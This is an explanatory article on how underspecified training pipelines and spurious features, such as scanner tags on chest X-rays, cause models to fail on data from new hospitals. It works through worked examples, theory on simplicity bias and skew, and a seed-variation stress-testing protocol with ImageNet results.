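# Underspecification and spurious features as causes of poor out-of-distribution prediction, with examples from medical imaging

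## What are underspecification and spurious features?

A procedure for training machine-learning models is underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on test data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data. A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but not in some setting where people will use the model. One example is surgical ink beside a suspicious mole. The models that an underspecified procedure can return may rely on different features, some of them spurious, and the usual test does not distinguish between these models.

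### Predictors, held-out tests and distribution shift

Suppose developers at hospital A want a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, and hospital B will later use it. The model is a predictor, a function that takes an image and returns either a label or a score that can be converted to a label. The training distribution is the probability distribution over all pairs of image and correct label that hospital A could produce. The developers have only a sample from it. They set part of the sample aside at random, fit the predictor to the rest, and measure how well it predicts the labels in the part they set aside.

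Because the split is random, the held-out images come from the same distribution as the training images, so this is an in-distribution (ID) test. A good result gives fairly strong assurance that the model will perform well on future patients at hospital A, as long as conditions there stay the same. It gives no assurance about hospital B, whose images are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different distribution.

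Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is one way to score such a test. Medical papers often report the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its predictions that are right. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

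A distribution shift (medical authors often write "dataset shift") is any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between training and use. It can happen within a single hospital over time, and *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* lists new clinical protocols and seasonal variation among the causes. Shifts between institutions can be very large. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* compares test cases from Duke University, Emory University and a third dataset, iCAD. At Duke, 36 of 78 masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in the iCAD data. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's. The study calls the difference in malignancy rates a prevalence shift and the difference in patients a population shift.

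Models commonly do worse after such a move. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, in which 81% lost accuracy on external data and nearly a quarter had their AUC fall by 0.1 or more. These figures don't show why a given model fails, but underspecification is one possible explanation.

### The near-optimal set

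The standard definition of underspecification comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022). The paper analyses the pipeline, which is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained and validated predictor. The pipeline includes the data, the architecture, the optimiser, the stopping rule, the validation step and the random seed, which is the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

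The definition needs a few pieces of notation. The architecture fixes a function class F, the collection of all predictors that the pipeline could in principle return. The training distribution is P. Each predictor f in F has a risk on P, which is its average loss over pairs drawn from P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where the loss ℓ measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the correct label is y. The pipeline looks for a predictor with low risk and confirms the result on held-out data. Usually many members of F have a risk about as low as the lowest attainable, and these form the near-optimal set, F\*. The pipeline returns one of them. It is underspecified when F\* contains many distinct predictors that it could have returned instead. This does harm when the members of F\* behave differently away from P, because the validation step has no means of preferring one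 to another.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a system of linear equations that has more unknowns than independent equations. Such a system does not determine a unique solution. For example, the single equation w₁ + w₂ = 1 holds for (1, 0), (0, 1), (3, −2) and every other point on the same line.

Suppose a model predicts a severity score from two features of a lung image. The first, x₁, measures the cloudiness of the lungs and equals the correct score. The second, x₂, measures the brightness of a tag on the image. The prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. At hospital A, the tag happens to be as bright as the lungs are cloudy, so x₂ = x₁ for every patient and the prediction equals (w₁ + w₂)x₁. This is correct for every patient whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all predict perfectly. Collecting more patients from hospital A doesn't help choose between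 them, because it only yields the same equation again. Hospital B uses no tags, so x₂ = 0 and the prediction becomes w₁x₁. The weights (1, 0) still give the right score there, but (0, 1) gives zero for every patient and (3, −2) triples every patient's severity.

D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, explain the same idea less formally, describing underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind for a model and those the pipeline enforces. Under this description, the missing requirement could be either fairness between social groups or performance at another hospital.

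Models rarely tie exactly on real test sets, so developers have to decide how close in accuracy two models must be to count as equally good. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) used a significance test. For each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and architecture, they trained 50 models that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. They then computed how far below the best model's accuracy another model had to fall before chance stopped being a plausible explanation. Only two of the 1,000 models fell that far, even though accuracies differed by as much as 16% in one combination, breast ultrasound with the ResNet50 architecture. This is partly because the test sets were limited. Models that the test can't distinguish may still differ in accuracy, and with more test patients, fewer models would count as equally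 good. But a developer has only the test patients at hand, and on those nearly every model was an equally defensible choice.

The size of the set also varies with the task. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that on two simple image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, every trained model performed within even a small tolerance of the best one. On more complex datasets, the set grew gradually as the tolerance widened.

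### Spurious features and shortcuts

The tag in the algebra example is a spurious feature. Such a feature's association with the label is often real in the setting the data came from, even though "spurious" suggests a coincidence. For example, cows mostly stand on grass, so a model that detects grass will usually be right about cows, but it can fail when a cow is on a beach.

A shortcut is a decision rule based on a spurious feature that works on ID tests. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing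 when the layout no longer matched the category. It had learned to use position, whereas a person would have used shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Shape, position and pixel count all solve the original task, so no number of test pictures with the original layout can show which one a network uses. A network that counted pixels would fail on pictures with randomised sizes.

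A shortcut therefore differs from overfitting because it also works on new examples from the same source as the training data. An overfitted rule fails on those examples, so a held-out test exposes overfitting but not a shortcut.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model will be used. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, note that a model meant to recognise birds in street scenes should rely on shape and ignore the background, while for recognising traffic signs or outlining structures in medical images, it can be sensible to favour colour or texture over shape. Knowledge of which features suit a task comes from outside the dataset. In the hospital example, a model used only at hospital A could legitimately rely on a tag that tracks severity, provided that staff never changed how they used the tag.

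### Two routes to failure on new data

A model that relies on a spurious feature and then fails at hospital B may have come to rely on that feature for either of two reasons. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish them because their remedies differ.

One is structural failure. Suppose that at hospital A a predictor that uses only the lungs is right for 90% of patients, and one that also uses the tag is right for 95%. The tag carries information that the lungs do not, so the best ID predictor has to use it. A good training pipeline will find such a predictor whatever the random seed, and more data from hospital A will only make this more certain. The lungs-only predictor, which would have worked at hospital B, is five percentage points less accurate at hospital A, so it falls outside any reasonably narrow near-optimal set. Because the best predictor for hospital A is not the best one for hospital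 B, the developers must change the data or the training objective to get a different result.

An underspecified failure involves no such conflict. Suppose a predictor can reach 95% ID accuracy using either the lungs or the tag alone, and that using both gains nothing. A sound predictor is then in the near-optimal set, but nothing in the pipeline selects it over the others. The predictor that training produces may depend on the random seed. Selecting the sound predictor need not reduce ID accuracy, but it requires a criterion that the original pipeline lacked.

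Comparing models that differ only in their random seed can help distinguish the two accounts. If the failure is structural, the models should all fail at hospital B in much the same way, but if underspecification causes it, some should fail badly and others hardly at all, even though their ID scores match. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this difference by retraining one pipeline many times and comparing the results.

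Wide differences between identically trained models show that the pipeline is underspecified, but similar failures do not prove that the best ID predictor had to use the spurious feature. A pipeline can consistently produce the same one of several equally good solutions. In the stars and moons example, shape was sufficient, so the failure was not structural in the sense above, yet a standard fully connected network learned to use position. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut. If fully connected networks learned to use position at every seed, they would all fail in the same way because of their architecture.

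### Where the concept came from

The statistician Leo Breiman described the underlying phenomenon two decades before the current term caught on. He named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of one incident (Breiman, 2001). His main example was linear regression. Choosing the best five of 30 variables means choosing among about 140,000 subsets, and generally many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest but imply that different variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He was concerned with explanation, because if several equations fit equally well, their fit doesn't show that any one of them describes how nature produced the data.

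Later work shifted the concern from explanations to the people who receive the predictions. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) defined predictive multiplicity as the existence of near-equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions. They counted as competitors all classifiers whose training error exceeds that of a baseline by at most a tolerance ε. In a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, they found a competitor that was only 1% less accurate than the best model but reversed its prediction for over 17% of individuals. Across all such competitors, the choice of model could change the prediction for 44% of individuals. The extent of disagreement also varies widely in medical imaging. Lockfisch and colleagues found that the 50 models in a group failed to agree unanimously on 1.2% of samples for blood-cell images,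 the mildest case, and on 50% for breast ultrasound, the worst.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, released as a preprint in November 2020 and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022, argued that underspecification is common in modern pipelines and a key reason why models perform worse than expected in use. Its evidence came from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, an essay on Breiman's paper, D'Amour (2021) admits that he noticed only after finishing the project that Breiman had already run a small version of its main experiment. He adds that the number of models that predict about equally well grew as predictions improved, contrary to what one might have hoped, because the gains came from searching ever larger families of models.

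Researchers do not agree on how to use the term "underspecification". Lockfisch and colleagues list it as another name for the Rashomon effect. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) review 80 papers in *Systemizing Multiplicity* and classify differences in OOD robustness as one of many kinds of multiplicity. Teney and colleagues use "the Rashomon effect" and "predictive multiplicity" for models' behaviour on data like the training data, and "underspecification" for their behaviour on other data.

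Mathematics gives good reason to side with Teney and colleagues. Two models can disagree about a patient only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of patients they disagree on cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues prove a version of this bound for a baseline model and a competitor whose error rate is at most ε higher, which can disagree on at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. Low error on familiar data therefore limits disagreement only on that data. Two models that each err on 2% of hospital A's patients can differ on at most 4% of them, but could still differ on every patient at hospital B.

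## Why does training not settle which features a model uses?

Training data can leave open which of two features a model should use. In an invented example, half the patients at hospital A have pneumonia, and two signs on the X-ray are associated with the diagnosis. One is lung opacity, the cloudiness that pneumonia causes, and the other is a tag that one of the scanners prints on the image. Each sign appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and is absent in 90% of those without, so it matches the diagnosis in 90% of training cases. The signs are independent given the diagnosis, so a mismatch in one doesn't change the chance of a mismatch in the other.

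An opacity-only rule predicts pneumonia whenever the lungs are cloudy, and a tag-only rule predicts it whenever the tag is present. Each is right for 90% of held-out patients. A third rule uses both signs and guesses at random when they disagree. Both signs match the diagnosis in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, and both mismatch in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They disagree in the other 18%, where a random guess is right half the time, so the third rule's accuracy is also 81% + 9% = 90%. No rule based on these two signs can do better, because a patient whose signs disagree is exactly as likely to have pneumonia as not.

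At hospital B the tag matches the diagnosis only 50% of the time. The opacity-only rule still scores 90% there, but the tag-only rule drops to 50%. The third rule scores 70%. It is right when both signs match the diagnosis, which happens in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of cases, and it is also right in half of the 50% of cases where the signs disagree, which adds 25%.

Now suppose that the tag had matched the diagnosis in 95% of hospital A's cases. The tag and the opacity would then disagree in 14% of cases, with the tag right in 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% and the opacity right in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. The most accurate rule for hospital A would follow the tag whenever they disagree, so it would be the tag-only rule, which scores 95% at hospital A and 50% at hospital B. This failure is structural because the opacity-only rule is five percentage points less accurate than the tag-only rule at hospital A.

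| Rule | Hospital A, tag matches 90% | Hospital A, tag matches 95% | Hospital B, tag matches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Tag only | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| Both, with a coin toss | 90% | 92.5% | 70% |

Whether the rules tie also depends on how the developers score them. In the original example, a model that counts how many of the two signs are present has an AUC of about 0.97 at hospital A, compared with 0.90 for either sign alone. Developers who select by AUC would therefore choose this model, which relies partly on the tag. At hospital B, its AUC would be 0.80, compared with 0.90 for opacity alone.

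More patients from hospital A would not break the tie in accuracy, although Teney and colleagues note that data from several settings may. They also propose a measure of how underspecified a task is. They find the largest subset of a model class whose members all have low training and validation error but disagree with one another on nearly every OOD input, then measure what fraction of the class it makes up. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for the yes-or-no tasks they discuss, because with only two possible answers, three models can't all disagree about the same patient. It makes more sense if the models only have to disagree often.

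### Three simple models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* works through three models that are simple enough to show exactly what the training data leave open. The first forecasts an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into those susceptible to infection (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), and the number infected changes over time according to

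dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so S is close to N and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only this difference.

For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two epidemics look alike early on, but in the standard solution of these equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and under 5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues simulated data from the model itself, so the equations were exactly right, and still found pairs of parameters that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair that the fitting procedure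 returned depended on its starting value of D. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

The second model is a neural network with one hidden layer. Its first-layer weights W are random and fixed, and training fits only the second-layer weights θ. The prediction for an input x is θ·σ(Wx), where σ is a simple nonlinear function. If the network has at least as many neurons as training examples, many choices of θ fit the examples perfectly. The analysis uses the θ with the smallest norm (the overall size of the weights), which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

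As the network and the dataset grow in proportion, models with different random draws of the weights W have indistinguishable in-distribution risk. Their predictions, however, differ almost as much as that level of risk allows, and each model is most vulnerable to a different shift of the inputs. D'Amour and colleagues computed the small shift that would most increase one model's risk. It roughly tripled that risk and barely affected models with other draws of W. An adversary who knows the weights could choose such a shift, but a change of hospital is unlikely to match one so closely. The result is therefore better evidence that equally good models have different weaknesses than that any of them will fail in ordinary use.

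The third model, which uses real data, is a polygenic risk score, a linear model that predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so researchers group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. Any variant in a cluster predicts about equally well in the population that supplied the data, whether it affects the trait or only accompanies a variant that does. In another population, those two variants may occur together less often.

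D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different set of representatives. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants the study classed as "non-British". The scores' rankings in the two groups were only weakly related, with a Spearman correlation of 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The score that used a popular software tool's default representatives was slightly better than the others on British participants but had no advantage on non-British participants.

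### Starting weights and data order

In the epidemic model, an arbitrary starting value determined which solution the procedure returned. Training a deep network involves many more arbitrary choices. Training starts from random weights, and gradient descent changes them in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of examples, so the result also depends on the order of the data. The same paper reports that changing the random seed altered the OOD behaviour of full-scale deep networks, but it is easier to see which rule each network learned in small artificial tasks.

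In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to classify strings of brackets. Each training string was either properly nested, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or had unequal numbers, so a network could classify them all by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The out-of-distribution strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were improperly nested, so the two rules gave opposite answers. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution data. On the out-of-distribution strings, 66 networks gave the counting rule's answer every time, while 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time.

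Li and colleagues separated the sources of randomness by comparing networks that differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of their data. Starting weights and data order had about equally large effects, and in the most extreme cases either one could change OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. Design choices also mattered. Of the 66 networks that always counted, 61 had one layer, five had three layers and none had two. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights during training, made counting more likely in networks with one or three layers and nesting more likely in those with two.

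On OOD strings, some networks used a rule that would have failed on the training data. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 classified OOD strings by the first bracket alone, which gives the wrong answer for half of the negative training examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up this rule early in training, then learned to suppress it on in-distribution strings but not on OOD ones.

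Other parts of the training data can also affect which feature a model uses, even if they don't directly show which one is right. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained language models to turn statements into questions. In the training questions, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main one. The two rules give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the correct question begins with "does" but the first-verb rule produces "doesn't". The models also practised copying statements word for word. When none of the copied statements had a clause like "who doesn't sing" interrupting the main sentence, none of the models trained from 50 random seeds learned the main-verb rule. When every copied statement had such a clause, most of the models learned it.

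When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, the random seed could determine which rule the model followed. Every run reached 100% accuracy on ID questions, but OOD accuracy settled near 100% in some runs and near 0% in others. In the remaining runs, OOD accuracy kept rising and falling during training while ID accuracy stayed perfect, so the rule those models followed also depended on when training stopped.

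Very small differences early in training can lead to different final networks. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network early in training, changed as little as one weight in the copy, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. The two ended in different minima, meaning that the loss rose along the straight line between their final weights. The same change later in training had no such effect, and networks that had already trained on another task were far more stable. Two networks in different minima may still rely on the same features, so the experiment doesn't show how often these differences matter on new data.

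### Simplicity bias

Training favors some features over others because gradient descent tends to learn simple features before complex ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias, though they define "simple" in different ways. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists several definitions, including the complexity of the smallest network that can learn a feature and the number of straight segments needed to separate the classes. Other work relates simplicity to a feature's size and position in the image. A bright tag that always appears in the same corner is simpler than pneumonia by any of these definitions.

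*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this process mathematically in one case. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a relation called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither of these values alone gives any information about the label. The third value is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining values are noise. A network that learns XOR is always right, so the best ID predictor does not need the third value.

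SGD nevertheless learns the third value first. Because that value correlates with the label by itself, the weights on it grow exponentially almost from the start. The weights for XOR initially grow at the same proportional rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently from the third value. These examples then contribute little to further learning, so the XOR weights almost stop growing.

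LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the spurious correlation and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when there is enough data that the model would learn XOR if the third value were uninformative. The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, so the exceptions become very rare and the shortcut becomes almost as accurate as the sound rule.

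If the exceptions remain common, the network may recover. In simulations with a large enough λ, some neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept using the third value. The theory for this case covers only an idealised single neuron, in which the XOR weight grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so XOR takes much longer to catch up when exceptions are rare.

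The strength of simplicity bias also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser with which a model learns different features at more similar speeds. The task was to recognise handwritten digits in images that also contained a spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Weakening simplicity bias therefore helps only if the spurious feature is the simpler or more prominent one.

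Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the amount of training data to this account. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A learner must first pay to describe its rule and then pay again for every label that the rule fails to predict with certainty. For a rule p and N training examples, the cost that matters is

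L(p) + N · K(p),

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description and K(p) is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible prediction. A simple rule has a small L, and an accurate one has a small K.

Suppose that a rule based on opacity takes 5,000 more bits to describe than one based on the tag but saves half a bit per patient. The opacity rule then gives the shorter total description only when there are more than 10,000 patients. More data from the same hospital helps here because the sound feature, opacity, is more predictive. If the two rules predicted equally well, they would need the same number of bits per patient, and the simpler rule would give the shorter total description for any amount of data.

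More data can also lead a model to rely on spurious features. A complex combination of background cues may reveal which hospital an image came from and so improve predictions at the training hospitals. With little data, the gain is too small to offset the longer description this rule requires, so the model uses the sound feature. With enough data, it switches to the more complex rule, which can cause a structural failure at a new hospital.

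Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digit images with two added features, a colour that was easy to learn and a set of watermarks that was hard to learn. They calculated the dataset sizes at which the theory predicts a change in the main feature and compared them with the sizes at which trained networks changed theirs. The correlation between the predicted and observed sizes was 0.976. However, the networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, but the features in a medical image are seldom so easy to separate.

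### Geometric and statistical skew

Training can lead a model to rely on a spurious feature even when the sound features are strongly predictive and the spurious one is no simpler. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied such tasks in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. In these tasks the sound features predict the label perfectly, and a linear boundary is enough to separate the classes. The spurious feature takes only two values, predicts the label imperfectly and is independent of the sound features given the label. Linear models still came to rely on it, and the paper traces this to two kinds of imbalance in the data.

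The models have the form h(x) = w·x + v·s + b, where x is the list of sound features, s is the spurious feature, and w and v are their weights. The label y is +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of h(x). An example's margin is y·h(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent with the usual losses approaches this classifier, up to an overall scale, if it runs long enough.

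This classifier would ignore s if a single sound feature always equaled the label. A weight of 1 on that feature would give every example a margin of 1, and any weight on s would only increase the total weight. But not all real examples are this easy to classify. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate digits or photographs using sound features alone grew as the training set grew. They suspect, but do not prove, that this is because larger samples include harder examples.

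This growth creates what they call a geometric skew. Most cows in a dataset may stand on grass and most camels on sand, with a few exceptions. A classifier that uses only the animals' shapes needs large weights to give all the examples a sufficient margin. A cheaper solution is to let the background separate the majority and to use shape only as much as the few exceptions require. Let r be the norm of the sound-feature weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the norm needed for all the examples. When s is +1 or −1, the weight v on the spurious feature satisfies

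1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r = 0.04, for example, v is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. As the spurious correlation weakens, exceptions become more common, r approaches 1, and the upper limit forces v towards zero.

Statistical skew can cause a failure even when the geometry is harmless, because training stops after a finite time. Suppose s matches the label in a share p of the examples. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, and the first step changes v, the weight on s, in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Later steps would eventually remove this weight, but gradients shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the influence of s relative to the sound features declines only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and more slowly when the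 correlation is stronger. Halving 1/ln t requires squaring t, for instance from a thousand units of training time to a million.

The factor 2p − 1 also appears in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), which allows the two features to differ in strength. Its linear model favours the spurious feature when that feature's strength multiplied by 2p − 1 exceeds the strength of the sound feature. The spurious feature must therefore be more than 1.25 times as strong as the sound one if it matches the label 90% of the time, and more than five times as strong if it matches 60% of the time. In experiments on synthetic data, the model's behaviour changed at this boundary.

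To test statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started with a balanced dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with a spurious feature that matched its label and once with one that didn't. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. This left the geometry of the data unchanged, because duplicates add no new points. But networks trained on the unbalanced data still relied more on the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

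In the tasks that the paper analyses, linear models do not rely on the spurious feature if both skews are absent. Deep networks on harder tasks can also fail in other ways, so removing the skews would not guarantee a sound model. The sound features alone predict the label perfectly, so the failures that the skews cause are not structural, but they can still recur at every seed. A dataset has only one max-margin classifier, so if geometric skew gives that classifier a large weight on the background, a linear model will approach the same flawed solution from any starting weights.

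## How can one show that a pipeline is underspecified?

Nobody can list the whole near-optimal set of a deep network, so researchers sample from it by training the same model repeatedly. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses a protocol with four steps:

1. Change one arbitrary part of the pipeline, usually the random seed, and keep everything else fixed.
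2. Retrain several times to get a group of models that differ only in that choice.
3. Check that the models perform about equally well on held-out ID data, so that all of them count as members of the near-optimal set.
4. Run them on one or more stress tests and measure how much their results differ.

A stress test measures a behaviour that in-distribution accuracy does not. If models retrained with the same pipeline get widely different scores on it, that is evidence of underspecification. A low average score is not enough, since it could also come from a structural failure. The test should measure something the intended use requires, because retrained networks always differ in some ways that don't matter.

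### Three kinds of stress test

A stratified test splits an ordinary test set into groups and measures performance in each. For example, D'Amour and colleagues compared the accuracy of a skin-condition classifier across skin types. Stratified tests require no new images, but some groups may be too small to give reliable results.

A shifted test measures average performance on data from a different distribution. Testers can create such data by altering existing images in ways that preserve the label, such as pixelating them. They can also collect new data under different conditions, such as eye photographs from a type of camera not used in training.

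A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on matched versions of the same input. In the hospital example, testers could erase the tag from each X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changes. This can reveal reliance on the tag even if average accuracy barely changes, because erasing the tag may correct some predictions and make others wrong.

D'Amour and colleagues combined the shifted and contrastive approaches to test a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Most patients have the relevant blood test in the morning as part of a routine panel. If a patient needs closer monitoring, staff may also test them at other times, often with a smaller panel. The timing and choice of tests therefore correlate with risk, but they depend on hospital routines that could change.

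The researchers trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three versions of the network's recurrent unit, the component that carries information forward in time. They shifted the times in the test records by a fixed number of hours and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between models. One model's risk estimates changed far more than those of another that differed only in its seed, and most of the decisions that flipped for a given patient and time did so in only one of the two models.

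Some of this fall may be legitimate, since kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests carry real medical information. But in a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamps performed just as well on ID data, which is direct evidence that the reliance on time of day was not structural.

### Checking that the differences are real

D'Amour and colleagues look at three properties of the variation between models. The first is its size, which they compare with the variation on the in-distribution test or with a familiar difference, such as the one between architectures. For example, they trained five copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed and tested them on StereoSet, which measures stereotyped associations. The copies' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which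 differed in size, architecture and training data.

The second property is whether ID performance predicts the variation in stress-test performance. If the models with the best ID scores also did best on the stress test, developers could use the ordinary test to choose between them, and it would be wrong to treat the models as tied. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation between the models' rankings on the two tests.

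Finally, the differences between the models' scores must be systematic. Every test set is finite, so even equally good models score slightly differently by chance. A permutation test estimates how much the scores would vary if errors fell at random among the models, and compares that with the observed variation.

Much of the variation in test accuracy between seeds can come from chance in which images the test set contains. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. Their test accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, but Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would have been only 0.033 points with unlimited test images. The quarter of networks that scored best on one half of the test images were only 0.02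 points better than average on the other half.

For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derives a simple approximation for the variance that comes from the limited size of the test set:

variance ≈ err/(2n),

where err is the average error rate and n is the number of test examples. With an error rate of 10% and 400 patients, this gives a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A spread of that size among retrained models would therefore be no evidence of underspecification. The formula assumes that when, say, 30% of the retrained models call a case positive, about 30% of such cases really are positive. This may not hold on shifted data.

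A second formula avoids this assumption. If εᵢ is the share of models that misclassify example i, independent errors would produce a variance of

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Subtracting this from the observed variance, with a small correction for n, gives an estimate of the real variance between models. Jordan applied this method to 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches. Models that were nearly tied on ordinary images therefore had real but modest differences on sketches. Jordan expects only about one pair in every 50 models to differ by more than a point on sketches.

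### Results for image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues applied the protocol to two image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, from different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of one pretrained network, the much larger Big Transfer model (BiT), meaning that they trained each copy further on data for a specific task. One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies artificial corruptions to ImageNet images, here at their highest intensity. The other, ObjectNet, consists of new photographs of objects from 113 of ImageNet's categories in more varied settings and positions.

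The table gives the average accuracy on each test, with the standard deviation between models, in percentage points, in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet-C, pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
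| ImageNet-C, brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The result is clearest for pixelated images, where the standard deviation of the ResNet-50 models' accuracy was 2.4 points, more than 20 times the 0.11 points on ordinary images. The BiT models were far more accurate on every corruption, but their accuracy still varied, most of all on contrast. A larger network with more pretraining data therefore did not remove underspecification. Changes in brightness produced little variation in either type of model.

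In-distribution accuracy poorly predicted accuracy on the corrupted images. For both groups of models, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations between the two all included zero. The intervals are wide because there were so few models, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Accuracy on one corruption was also only weakly related to accuracy on another, so a pipeline needs a separate stress test for each kind of shift that matters.

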